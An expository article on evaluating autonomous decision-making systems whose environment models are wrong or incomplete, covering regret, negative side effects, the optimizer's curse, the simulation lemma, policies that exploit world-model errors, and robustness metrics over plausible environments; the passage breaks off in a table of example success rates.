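# Measuring the robustness and reliability of decision-making systems whose models are wrong or incomplete

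## What it means for a decision-making system to have a wrong model

An autonomous decision-making system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to meet an objective. Delivery robots choose routes, clinical programs recommend doses, and language-model agents (programs built around a text-generating model) choose which software tool to call next. Each relies on a model of its environment, which is an account of what situation it is in, what it can do there and what will probably follow. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that gaps in such a model are inevitable, whether a designer writes it by hand or a program learns it from data. Nobody can anticipate all the relevant details of an open environment, and a planner that considered them all would need too much computation.

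Research on robustness and reliability therefore takes the flawed model as given and asks how well the system performs with it.

### Policies, values and three environments

Most of the theory is based on the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts. The first two are the set of states the system can be in and the set of actions it can take. The transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward R(s, a) measures how good or bad each step is. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

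A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for a completed delivery and 0 for everything else, and γ is 1, the policy's value is its success rate.

A policy's value depends on the environment it runs in, and an evaluator deals with at least three. The decision model is the one the system uses to choose its actions. The test environment is the setting, simulated or physical, where someone scores the policy. The deployment environment is the real setting where the system will work. All three can be written as MDPs, but they may not agree. Sometimes the decision model is an explicit table or program that a planner searches. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error on reward) may contain no such table, but the simulator or data used in training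 serves the same purpose, because training fits the policy to the regularities in it.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by route A, which has ten segments, or route B, which has three rougher ones. A slip on any segment ends the delivery, and slips on different segments are independent. In the robot's decision model, the chance of a slip is 0.01 per segment on A and 0.04 on B. The predicted chance of success is then 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, on A and 0.96³, or 88.5%, on B, so the robot takes A.

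If the real slip rate on A is 0.03, perhaps because the paving is rougher than the designers thought, route A succeeds 0.97¹⁰ of the time, or 73.7%. The prediction error is 16.7 percentage points (90.4 minus 73.7). The robot also chose the worse route, since B would have succeeded 88.5% of the time. The loss from that choice is the regret, defined as the value of the best available policy in an environment minus the value of the policy under test in the same environment. Here the regret is 14.7 percentage points, calculated before rounding.

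Either figure can be zero when the other is not. If A's real slip rate is 0.012, the model is wrong by a fifth of its own estimate, but A succeeds 88.6% of the time and is still slightly better than B, so the robot loses nothing by taking it. If instead the model has A exactly right but B's real slip rate is 0.02, A succeeds 90.4% of the time, as the robot predicted, but B would have succeeded 94.1% of the time. An evaluator who compared predictions with results only on the route taken would find no error.

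| Real slip rate, A | Real slip rate, B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Prediction error (points) | Regret of choosing A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.04 | 90.4% | 88.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.012 | 0.04 | 88.6% | 88.5% | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.030 | 0.04 | 73.7% | 88.5% | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| 0.010 | 0.02 | 90.4% | 94.1% | 0 | 3.7 |

A model can be wrong in ways that do not matter to the decision. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car has to slow down regardless of how many pedestrians there are or what colour shirts they are wearing. The number of pedestrians matters only if the car is also trying to save time and could take a detour. Whether an omission counts as a defect therefore depends on the system's goal and the actions available to it.

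Regret seems to be the better measure for most purposes, but it requires more information. The evaluator needs to know how the untried options would have done in the real environment, which is easy in an invented example but hard in practice. Regret is also defined for a single environment, so an evaluator who considers many possible environments has to combine the regrets from each.

### Four kinds of fault

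A planner typically scores an action with a formula like this:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward R plus the discounted value of each state s′ it might lead to, weighted by the probability P of reaching that state. This calculation can be wrong if the probabilities are wrong, the current state s lacks a feature that matters, the sum leaves out a possible outcome s′, or the reward omits something people care about.

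**Wrong probabilities.** In the two-route example, the model has the right states and outcomes but the wrong probabilities. More data can sometimes correct them. But *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) focuses on a case it describes as common, in which no model that the learning algorithm could produce matches the real transitions everywhere. No amount of data can then make the model perfectly accurate, so the system has to decide well with a flawed model.

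**Missing features of the state.** *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. A car trained in it will keep driving confidently when an ambulance comes up behind, because its representation of the road is the same with or without the ambulance. Many real states that require different actions correspond to a single simulated state. Further training in that simulator cannot help, because the simulator does not include the features that distinguish them.

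Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a simulated state a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that map to it. One unacceptable action during testing therefore proves that a blind spot exists, but no number of acceptable ones rules it out, because the action might still be unacceptable in another real state that looks identical to the system.

The distinction between these first two faults depends partly on how we describe the problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification* (2021) points out that one can treat an unknown parameter of the environment as a part of the state that the system cannot observe. On that view, our robot's fault is better described as a hidden variable, the condition of the paving, than as a wrong slip rate.

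**Missing outcomes.** Designers sometimes leave outcomes out of a model on purpose, because planning over fewer of them is faster. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, describe a robot on a sidewalk that has a 0.1 chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 0.02 chance at low speed. If the reduced model ignores sliding and the robot slides anyway, the usual remedy is to compute a new plan then, when the robot is already in traffic. A missing outcome is formally just a probability set to zero, but in practice it is often worse than a misjudged probability, because the policy may contain no action for the state the system ends up in.

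A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows this fault in a real vehicle, alongside others. An automated Uber test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the Highway Accident Report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, and it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. The system might still have predicted from her speed that she would cross if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the model was also missing a feature of the state. The system recognised an emergency only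 1.2 seconds before impact. There were also faults outside the model, as the design held back emergency braking and the human operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds.

A system may predict events well and still do harm because its reward gives that harm no weight. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an automated car that yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules but drives through puddles at full speed, soaking people on the pavement. If the objective is to minimize travel time, driving fast through the puddle is optimal. The researchers call such results negative side effects, meaning undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones.

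An evaluator who computes regret with the system's own reward will not detect this fault. The puddle-splashing policy has zero regret by that measure. Saisubramanian and colleagues sort side effects by seven properties: how severe they are, whether they can be reversed, whether the system can avoid them and still do its task, how often they occur, whether they occur with certainty or only with some probability, whether the system can observe them, and whether they stop it from completing the task. The last property matters most for measurement, because a side effect lowers the success rate only if it blocks the task. The researchers note that side effects that don't block the task are typically hard to identify at design time.

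Two incidents with delivery robots in 2026 look like this second sort. In June, a DoorDash robot drove into a police operation and stayed until a technician came to remove it, as Geo News reported in *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026). The company said the robot had done exactly what it was trained to do, and had stopped and waited safely. That may well be true, but the robot was still in the way of the police. At the end of August, several Coco robots left their station in Chicago, rerouted at the same moment and blocked a sidewalk. The company apologized, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A score that counted only completed deliveries might have barely reflected either incident.

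A side effect can occur even when the objective is well chosen. Automated cars in Boston used to stop for seagulls that stood in the road and would not move. Everyone wanted the cars to avoid hitting obstacles, but the cars' model did not include the outcome that edging forward would startle the birds. The developers later added it. An evaluator who sees a side effect therefore has to find out which of the four faults produced it, because changing the reward would not have fixed the problem with the seagulls.

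### Robustness and reliability

Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when the environment differs from its decision model. Reliability is how dependably the system performs as required over repeated use under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, draws on an international standard to make a similar distinction. It ties reliability to given conditions and a given time interval, and robustness to "a variety of circumstances".

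A system can have either without the other. Take a robot that completes 998 of 1,000 deliveries on the dry campus paths it was built for, and six in ten when the same paths are wet. If the stated conditions are dry paths, it is very reliable. It is not robust. A second robot completes about 70% of its deliveries on dry paths, on wet ones and in crowds. Its performance holds up across all three, and nobody would depend on it for medicine. (A robot that never left its depot would be perfectly robust in this narrow sense, with a success rate of zero in all weathers, which is why a robustness figure means little without the level of performance beside it.)

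Definitions of robustness and reliability vary a good deal. An ISO/IEC draft standard on neural networks notes that a related standard makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists it as one of four dimensions of reliability. Older software-engineering definitions, collected in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), treat the two as separate properties. The distinction is useful for measurement because robustness is tested by varying the environment, while reliability is tested by repeating the task under conditions that stay within stated limits.

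Robustness and reliability claims both require a definition of failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence stops being valid when those conditions change materially. In their view, average accuracy on a benchmark measures capability and does not support a reliability claim.

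### The stand-in problem

All these definitions refer to the deployment environment, which nobody observes in full. The evaluator instead uses a stand-in, such as a simulator, a closed test course, past records or a set of environments that seem possible, so every score depends on both the policy and the stand-in.

The trouble is worst when the stand-in shares the decision model's mistakes. Suppose the team that built the delivery robot also builds its simulator, from the same survey of the paving, and sets the slip rate on A to 0.01. The simulator will report about 90.4% for route A. A million runs will report it with great precision, and the real figure will still be 73.7%. (A score that the system computes in its own model also tends to run high for a further reason, which has to do with the act of choosing the best-looking option.)

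NIST rightly asks for realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, but when a system's model is wrong or incomplete, judging whether a test set is representative requires some of the missing knowledge. The difficulty extends beyond robots. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

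Even long field experience covers only part of the environment. When one of Coco's robots shattered a glass bus shelter in Chicago, the company's head of safety told The Spokesman-Review, in *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, that it was the first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries. If that record is right, a thousand-mile trial would almost certainly have included no such collision. An evaluator can still report which stand-in for the environment produced a score, and can separately check that stand-in against the parts of the real environment that can be observed.

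## Why a score computed in the system's own model tends to be too high

A score computed in the decision model carries over the model's mistakes, such as a slip rate taken from a bad survey of the paving. The chosen policy's score also tends to be too high, even if the model is just as likely to underrate a policy as to overrate it. This is because a planner compares many policies in its model and keeps the one with the highest predicted value, which favours policies that the model overrates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

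### The best of ten equal policies

Suppose a team has ten policies for the delivery robot, each of which would complete 80% of deliveries in the long run, and tries each one 100 times. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the team will pick the policy with the highest one, and the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. The team should therefore expect the chosen policy to score about 86% in the trial and 80% afterwards.

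The factor of 1.54 assumes independent, normally distributed errors. For fewer options, Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's factors of 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. Adding options increases the overestimate, but by less each time. For thirty options the factor is only around two, according to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

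The direction of the error does not depend on the normal distribution. The winner has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best policy's, while its true value is at most as high. The winner's error (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the best policy's error. Which policy is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so if the estimates are unbiased, that policy's average error is zero, and the winner's average error cannot be below zero.

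The overestimate is largest when the policies are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing is one standard deviation of the estimates, the decision maker picks the truly best option 73% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high. If the spacing is three standard deviations, the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time, and the estimate is on average 0.07 standard deviations too high. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

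Shared errors also weaken the effect. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker will then choose an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. But shared errors can still make individual estimates inaccurate. A survey that misjudges the paving on every route may not favor any route, but it can leave every predicted success rate far from the truth.

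### Planning from estimated probabilities

A planner usually estimates transition probabilities and rewards from data and then searches for the best policy in the resulting model, rather than trying out candidates one by one. With 64 states and two actions, there are 2⁶⁴ policies that assign one action to each state, or about 18 billion billion. The planner computes all their values from the same data, so the errors are strongly correlated, and we have to measure the size of the bias instead of reading it from the factors above.

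In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (2007), Mannor, Simester and colleagues used the records of a mail-order company that sold women's clothing, covering 1.72 million customers and 133 mailings over about six years. At each mailing, the company chose whether to send each customer a catalogue, which cost about 65 cents. The researchers sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought something, how many items they had bought and how much they had paid per item. They treated the model estimated from all the data as the true one. In that model, with a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing period, the company's historical policy was worth $28.54 per customer and the best possible policy $33.59.

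The researchers first held the historical policy fixed and estimated its value from 250 separate slices of the data. The estimates averaged $28.65, which is statistically indistinguishable from $28.54. They had a standard deviation of $0.97 but almost no bias.

They then had a planner find the best policy for a slice of the data, and compared the policy's predicted value with its value in a model estimated from the rest. Even when the slice was 1% of the data, or about 1.6 million observations, the prediction was too high by an average of about 6.3% of the optimal value, or $2.12. That is two-fifths of the $5.05 that the best policy gains over the historical one. With 20% of the data, the overestimate fell to between 0.4% and 1.8%, depending on the discount factor, and the planned policies were 0.4% to 1% worse than the optimum.

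A company that used such a policy would probably see larger errors than Mannor and colleagues found, because they isolated the errors that come from limited data. They treated the full-data model as true and sampled single transitions instead of whole customer histories, which guaranteed that the Markov assumption held. If two customers in the same state respond differently to a catalogue, the models fitted to each slice of the data will all miss that difference, and comparing them will not reveal it.

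### The simulation lemma

The optimizer's curse explains why the score is likely to be too high. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, puts an upper bound on the error. It compares a fixed policy's value V in the real environment with its value V̂ in the model.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of any state. Let ε_T be the largest transition error, measured by the L1 distance: for each state, add up the absolute differences between the real and the modelled probability of every possible next state. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma as:

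|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

To derive it, write each value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and subtract one from the other:

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

Here R and P are the rewards and transition probabilities under the policy.

- The reward term is at most ε_R.
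- The middle term comes from misplaced probability. The L1 distance counts each misplaced bit twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess, so the model misplaces at most ε_T/2. No two states can differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can earn. The term is therefore at most γε_T / (2(1 − γ)).
- The last term is the same gap in value one step later, discounted by γ. If D is the largest gap in any state, this term is at most γD.

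Together these give D ≤ ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

A transition error of 0.01 means that the model misplaces at most half a percentage point of probability at each step, which most engineers would consider very good. With correct rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, and the most that any policy can earn is 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is only 0.45 out of 10. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of this horizon for transition errors, and that reward errors are less severe.

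The figure of 49.5 is a ceiling, and an evaluator should not read it as an estimate of the actual error. The derivation assumes that the model makes its largest permitted error at every step, always in the same direction, and always by moving probability between the best possible state and the worst. It also counts some errors more than once. Lobel and Parr note that the recursion lets the model misplace a fresh half-point of probability at each step, even from paths that have already diverged, until the total exceeds 100%. They track instead how far the real and modelled distributions over states still overlap. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to a tighter bound:

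|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same example, this gives 33.1. The difference grows with the size of the error, and the original bound eventually exceeds the highest possible value.

| Transition error (L1) | Original bound | Tight bound | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 148.5 | 59.8 | 100 |

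Lobel and Parr describe a case that reaches the tight bound, so nobody can lower the bound without knowing more about the problem. The case compares two environments. One has a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its value is 100. The other is identical except for a 0.5% chance per step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward, which lowers the value to 66.9. If the first is the decision model and the second is reality, the model omits a rare, permanent failure and its score is 33.1 too high.

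Most cases are milder, partly because errors in states that the policy never visits don't make the score less accurate. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a version of the lemma that counts the one-step errors along the path the policy follows in the real environment. But a planner may well choose a policy whose path leads to states where the model's predictions are too favorable. The 2022 survey gives another version of the lemma, with an extra term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. When a planner finds a new and apparently better policy, that policy often leads to states that the data doesn't cover well.

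The bound on regret is looser because the planner may overestimate the value of the policy it chooses and also underestimate the value of the best one, each by as much as the value error. Lobel and Parr therefore bound the loss from planning in the wrong model at twice the value error, or 66.2 in the example.

### Better predictions and worse decisions

Training the model to predict better does not reliably help. Designers usually train a model to assign high probability to the next state that actually occurred, but then use it to choose actions. In the experiments in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that the likelihood of these one-step predictions did not always correlate with how well the system performed its task. They called this objective mismatch. A model that is accurate almost everywhere may still be wrong where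 accuracy matters for the task.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an image-prediction model with limited capacity. The model may concentrate on the background, because that reliably reduces the average error per pixel, and neglect small moving objects, which are usually what matters for a car or a robot arm.

Optimization can make the mismatch worse. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong. It may also act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors, in which case the poor model does no harm. Eysenbach and colleagues proposed training the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the real return. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) later proposed a taxonomy of methods of this kind in *A Unified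 View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They still described the best way to learn a model as an unresolved question.

### Policies that exploit errors in the model

Some of the clearest cases come from robots that learn inside a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of each action. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid robot whose task was to grab a box. In one simulated run, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and an invisible force pulled the box towards it. The policy earned high rewards in both runs, but neither approach would work with a real box.

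The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar error in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. The world model predicted that some grasps that missed the cube would attach it to the arm. A better search algorithm cannot correct the world model's error, and might find these grasps more efficiently.

Each team corrected its model with data from running the exploiting policy outside it. The humanoid's developers ran the policy on the real robot and trained the model on recordings of what happened. The cube researchers collected the planner's failures, fine-tuned the world model on them and retrained the planner. Success on the harder version of the task rose from 66.6% to 84.8% with one world model and from 83.4% to 88.6% with another. They do not claim to have solved the problem, because nobody can yet predict when exploitation will recur.

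Planners do not always exploit errors in their models. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, over ten test episodes for each of three training runs, and found only small differences. The differences were probably small because the system predicted only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step, which gave errors little time to build up. This fits the simulation lemma, in which the length of the horizon has the largest effect on the error bound. The comparison covers only one task, though, and the learned models for other tasks may be less accurate.

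*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. By this definition, the delivery robot's model is exploitable if the real slip rate on route A is 0.03, but not if it is 0.012, because the model then still ranks the two routes correctly.

The main result is that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. If policies may change their behaviour over time, any model whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking must reverse at least one pair, unless one of the two rankings rates all policies the same. Exploitation can also occur when the choice is restricted to a finite list. These theorems establish only that a reversed pair exists. The planner may never choose between those two policies, and the loss may be tiny if it does.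 The paper therefore defines a relaxed condition that tolerates small reversals, and derives a planning horizon within which a system can avoid larger ones.

A model's accuracy on recorded data is weak evidence of how reliable it will be when a planner searches it. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing whether a policy can exploit visual artefacts, loopholes in the reward, false contacts or mistakes about when a task has ended. A model that fails this test may still be useful for ranking policies over short horizons, but the survey considers it unsafe for training policies unattended.

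### The same fault in robust planning

A robust planner evaluates policies across a set of plausible environments instead of a single model and chooses, for instance, the policy whose worst result is best. This protects against model errors that the set covers, but the score is still computed from the planner's own assumptions.

Suppose the robot's designers believe the slip rate per segment is between 0.01 and 0.02 on route A and between 0.03 and 0.05 on route B. In the worst case, A succeeds 81.7% of the time and B 85.7%, so the robust choice is B. Tests of B with slip rates in this range will show a success rate of at least 85.7%, apart from chance variation. But if the real slip rate on B is 0.08, above the assumed range, the robot will succeed only 77.9% of the time.

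Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, state that if the plausible set contains the real environment with probability 95%, the robust score is a lower bound on the policy's real value with probability 95%. Testing the policy inside the set doesn't show whether the set contains the real environment with that probability.

They also show how much the score depends on the set's shape. In one of their examples, there is only one possible action and therefore only one policy. They build two plausible sets of roughly equal volume from the same data, each containing the true probabilities with 80% confidence. The guaranteed return is 0.16 under one set and −0.06 under the other, and both guarantees are correct. If an evaluator compares two robust policies, each scored on its own set, the difference in scores might therefore come almost entirely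 from the sets.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to score a policy on data that was not used to choose it. Mannor and colleagues recommend splitting the records in two, using one part for planning and the other to estimate the policy's value. This removes the selection bias if the errors in the two parts are independent. They are not independent if the analyst fits the same wrong formula to both parts, because both then contain the formula's error. Holding out data also does not improve the policy, and it leaves fewer records for planning.

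A separately built evaluation model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the decision model. For example, two world models trained on the same recordings may both wrongly predict that a box will float into a robot's hand. Learned evaluation models are also especially unreliable at reproducing failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the errors that policies make and the scene changes that turn a success into a failure, and found substantial gaps. Such a model could therefore give a roughly correct success rate but a wrong estimate of how close the policy is to failing.

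Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards what one expected beforehand. If the true values of the policies vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, both normally distributed, then the corrected value is:

corrected value = m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (estimate − m)

In the trial of ten policies, σ was 4 points and the winner scored about 86%. If the team expects policies to average 80% with a spread of 4 points, the corrected score is 83%. The corrected score falls to 81.2% if the team expects a spread of 2 points, and to 80% if it believes all the policies are equally good.

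Shrinkage can also change which policy scores highest. Suppose one policy scored 84% in 400 trials and another scored 88% in 25 trials, so that their errors have standard deviations of about 2 and 8 points. If policies' true scores are expected to average 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the corrected scores are 83.2% and 81.6%, which puts the policy with more trials ahead.

The values of m and τ are hard to know. Ben-Haim objects to the method's need for probability distributions, asking "where do you get these pdf's?" A team with a long record of similar policies may have a good answer, but a team with a new kind of robot probably does not. If the second team's expectations are too optimistic, its corrected score will be too high.

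A version for planners has the same limit. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, choose the policy with the highest average value across many models that are consistent with the data, and prove that its predicted value is then correct on average. They tested this on a small problem with five states, three actions and 100 recorded transitions. Planning directly in the estimated model gave predictions that were clearly too high. Planning in the average of the possible models reduced the excess slightly, and averaging the values across the models removed it. But both the proof and the test assume that real environments follow the planner's prior assumptions, which they may not.

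Real trials avoid the assumptions about the model, at least for the conditions tested. They are expensive, so a team can usually afford them for only a few policies, though it can get more use out of them by also using the results to correct a simulator. Selection can still bias the score. If the team fixes one policy in advance and runs it 100 times on real paths, the score is unbiased, with a standard error of 4 points if the true rate is 80%. If it runs ten such policies and reports the winner's score, it will again tend to report 86% for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time. To avoid this bias, it needs to run the winner again and report only the new runs.

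## Choosing the test environments and combining the results into one figure

Testing a robot on real paths gives a score for those paths in that week's weather. To find out how the robot would do elsewhere, an evaluator has to test it in several environments, most of them simulated. The evaluator must choose which environments to include and how to combine the scores into one figure. Either choice can change which policy ranks first.

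### Building the plausible set

The plausible set is the collection of environments that the evaluator treats as possible. Researchers in robust optimization call it an uncertainty set or an ambiguity set.

Many evaluators build the set from parameter ranges. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for simulated robots, works this way. Its reference environment for HalfCheetah, a running robot, has a ground friction of 0.4, a torso mass of 6.36 and a back thigh mass of 1.53. The largest plausible set for this robot lets friction vary from 0.1 to 4.0, torso mass from 0.1 to 7.0 and back thigh mass from 0.1 to 3.0. The software lays an even grid over these ranges, and the evaluator runs the policy at every grid point. Ten values per parameter give 1,000 environments, and a fourth parameter would raise that to 10,000.

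An evenly spaced grid gives a lot of weight to unusual conditions. About 82% of the friction range lies above 0.8, twice the reference value, so an average over the grid mostly reflects performance on ground with far more grip than the reference. If the friction values rose by equal ratios instead (0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on), the share above 0.8 would be about 44%.

Water planners often look 70 to 100 years ahead, and the people involved may not agree on how the climate or demand will change, let alone on how likely each change is. Planners call this deep uncertainty and work with scenarios, each describing one possible future. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, use a common division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen), explorative (what could happen) and normative (how a particular future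 could come about, such as one in which a plan fails). They note that workshops with stakeholders generally produce a few scenarios aimed at particular concerns, whereas sampling the inputs of a computer model produces many scenarios that cover the inputs' ranges evenly.

Some planners work from explicit rules about actions instead of physical parameters. Each rule lists an action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can work, and its effects. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the person who writes the rules mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible. Each marked item is either real or not, so K marked items give 2ᴷ complete models, or completions. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it reaches its goal:

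R(π) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), summed over every completion Dᵢ in which π succeeds

If the writer gives no probabilities, each item gets a probability of one half. All completions are then equally likely, and R is the share of completions in which the plan works. In one example, a plan has two actions. The first achieves the goal but may have an extra precondition that does not hold, and the second may or may not achieve the goal by itself. The second action may also have a side effect, which makes three marked items and eight completions. The plan fails only if the first action has the extra precondition and the second does not achieve the goal. That happens in two of the eight completions, so the robustness is 0.75. If the writer thinks the extra precondition is 90% likely, the robustness falls to 0.55.

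A robustness of 0.75 does not mean that the plan will work three times out of four. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose gripper may have an internal fault that stops it from picking up heavy balls. Attempts to pick up a heavy ball will either all fail or all succeed, depending on whether the gripper has the fault. Trying again therefore doesn't help, although it would if the gripper slipped at random.

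All these methods vary only the factors that somebody listed. The driving simulator without emergency vehicles would still lack them even if an evaluator tried every value of friction, traffic density and fog. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the real model is one of the completions, and any score over a plausible set depends on a similar assumption.

### How much the choice of environments matters

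*Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) measured how the choice of scenarios affects robustness results in the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical case about lake pollution. The choice had a large effect on each option's robustness value but a relatively small effect on how the options ranked.

If this holds more widely, two evaluators with different plausible sets should not compare their figures, but they may still agree on which policy is better. The result comes from one case, though, and it is easy to construct an example where the ranking changes too (there is one below). McPhail and colleagues (2021) recommend that an evaluator who is unsure about the scenarios recalculate the ranking with each candidate set. If the rankings are similar, the choice of scenarios doesn't matter much for the decision. If they differ, someone has to use judgement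 or accept that the analysis cannot identify the most robust option.

### From a list of scores to one figure

There are many ways to summarize performance over a set of environments. In a review of eleven of them, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, showed that each can be broken down into the same three steps:

1. Transform each score, or leave it as it is. The evaluator can convert a score into a regret, or into a simple yes or no for whether it meets a requirement.
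2. Select which environments to count, such as all of them, the worst one or the worst half.
3. Summarize the remaining numbers, usually with a mean. If only one number remains, there is nothing to do.

Vᵢ is a policy's value in environment i, Vᵢ* is the best available value there, and n is the number of environments. The most common figures, listed below, all give each environment equal weight, but an evaluator who has real probabilities for the environments can change the weights.

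| Figure | Transform | Select | Summarize | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | all | mean | (1/n) Σ Vᵢ |
| Worst case | none | the worst | – | min Vᵢ |
| α-percentile | none | one near the bottom | – | the largest t such that Vᵢ ≥ t in at least a share 1 − α of environments |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | none | the worst share α | mean | max over t of [t − (1/(αn)) Σ max(0, t − Vᵢ)] |
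| Maximum regret | Vᵢ* − Vᵢ | the worst | – | max (Vᵢ* − Vᵢ) |
| Share above a threshold c | 1 if Vᵢ ≥ c, otherwise 0 | all | mean | (number of environments with Vᵢ ≥ c) / n |

CVaR was not among the eleven, but it fits the scheme easily. When the worst share α comes to a whole number of environments, CVaR is the mean of the lowest scores. The formula looks complicated because it also has to handle cases where α does not come to a whole number.

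The method of combining the results largely determines how cautious the figure is. The most cautious method is to use the worst score, and the least cautious is to use the best. Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the two, so it can fall anywhere in between, depending on the weight.

Some of the eleven figures measure how much the scores vary. A low variance does not guarantee robustness, since a robot that never leaves its depot has a variance of zero. McPhail and colleagues also point out that variance treats good and bad deviations alike.

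### Three policies in five environments

Suppose a team tests three policies for the delivery robot in five simulated environments, with these success rates:

| Policy | Dry | Wet | Dark | Crowded | Icy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 20% |
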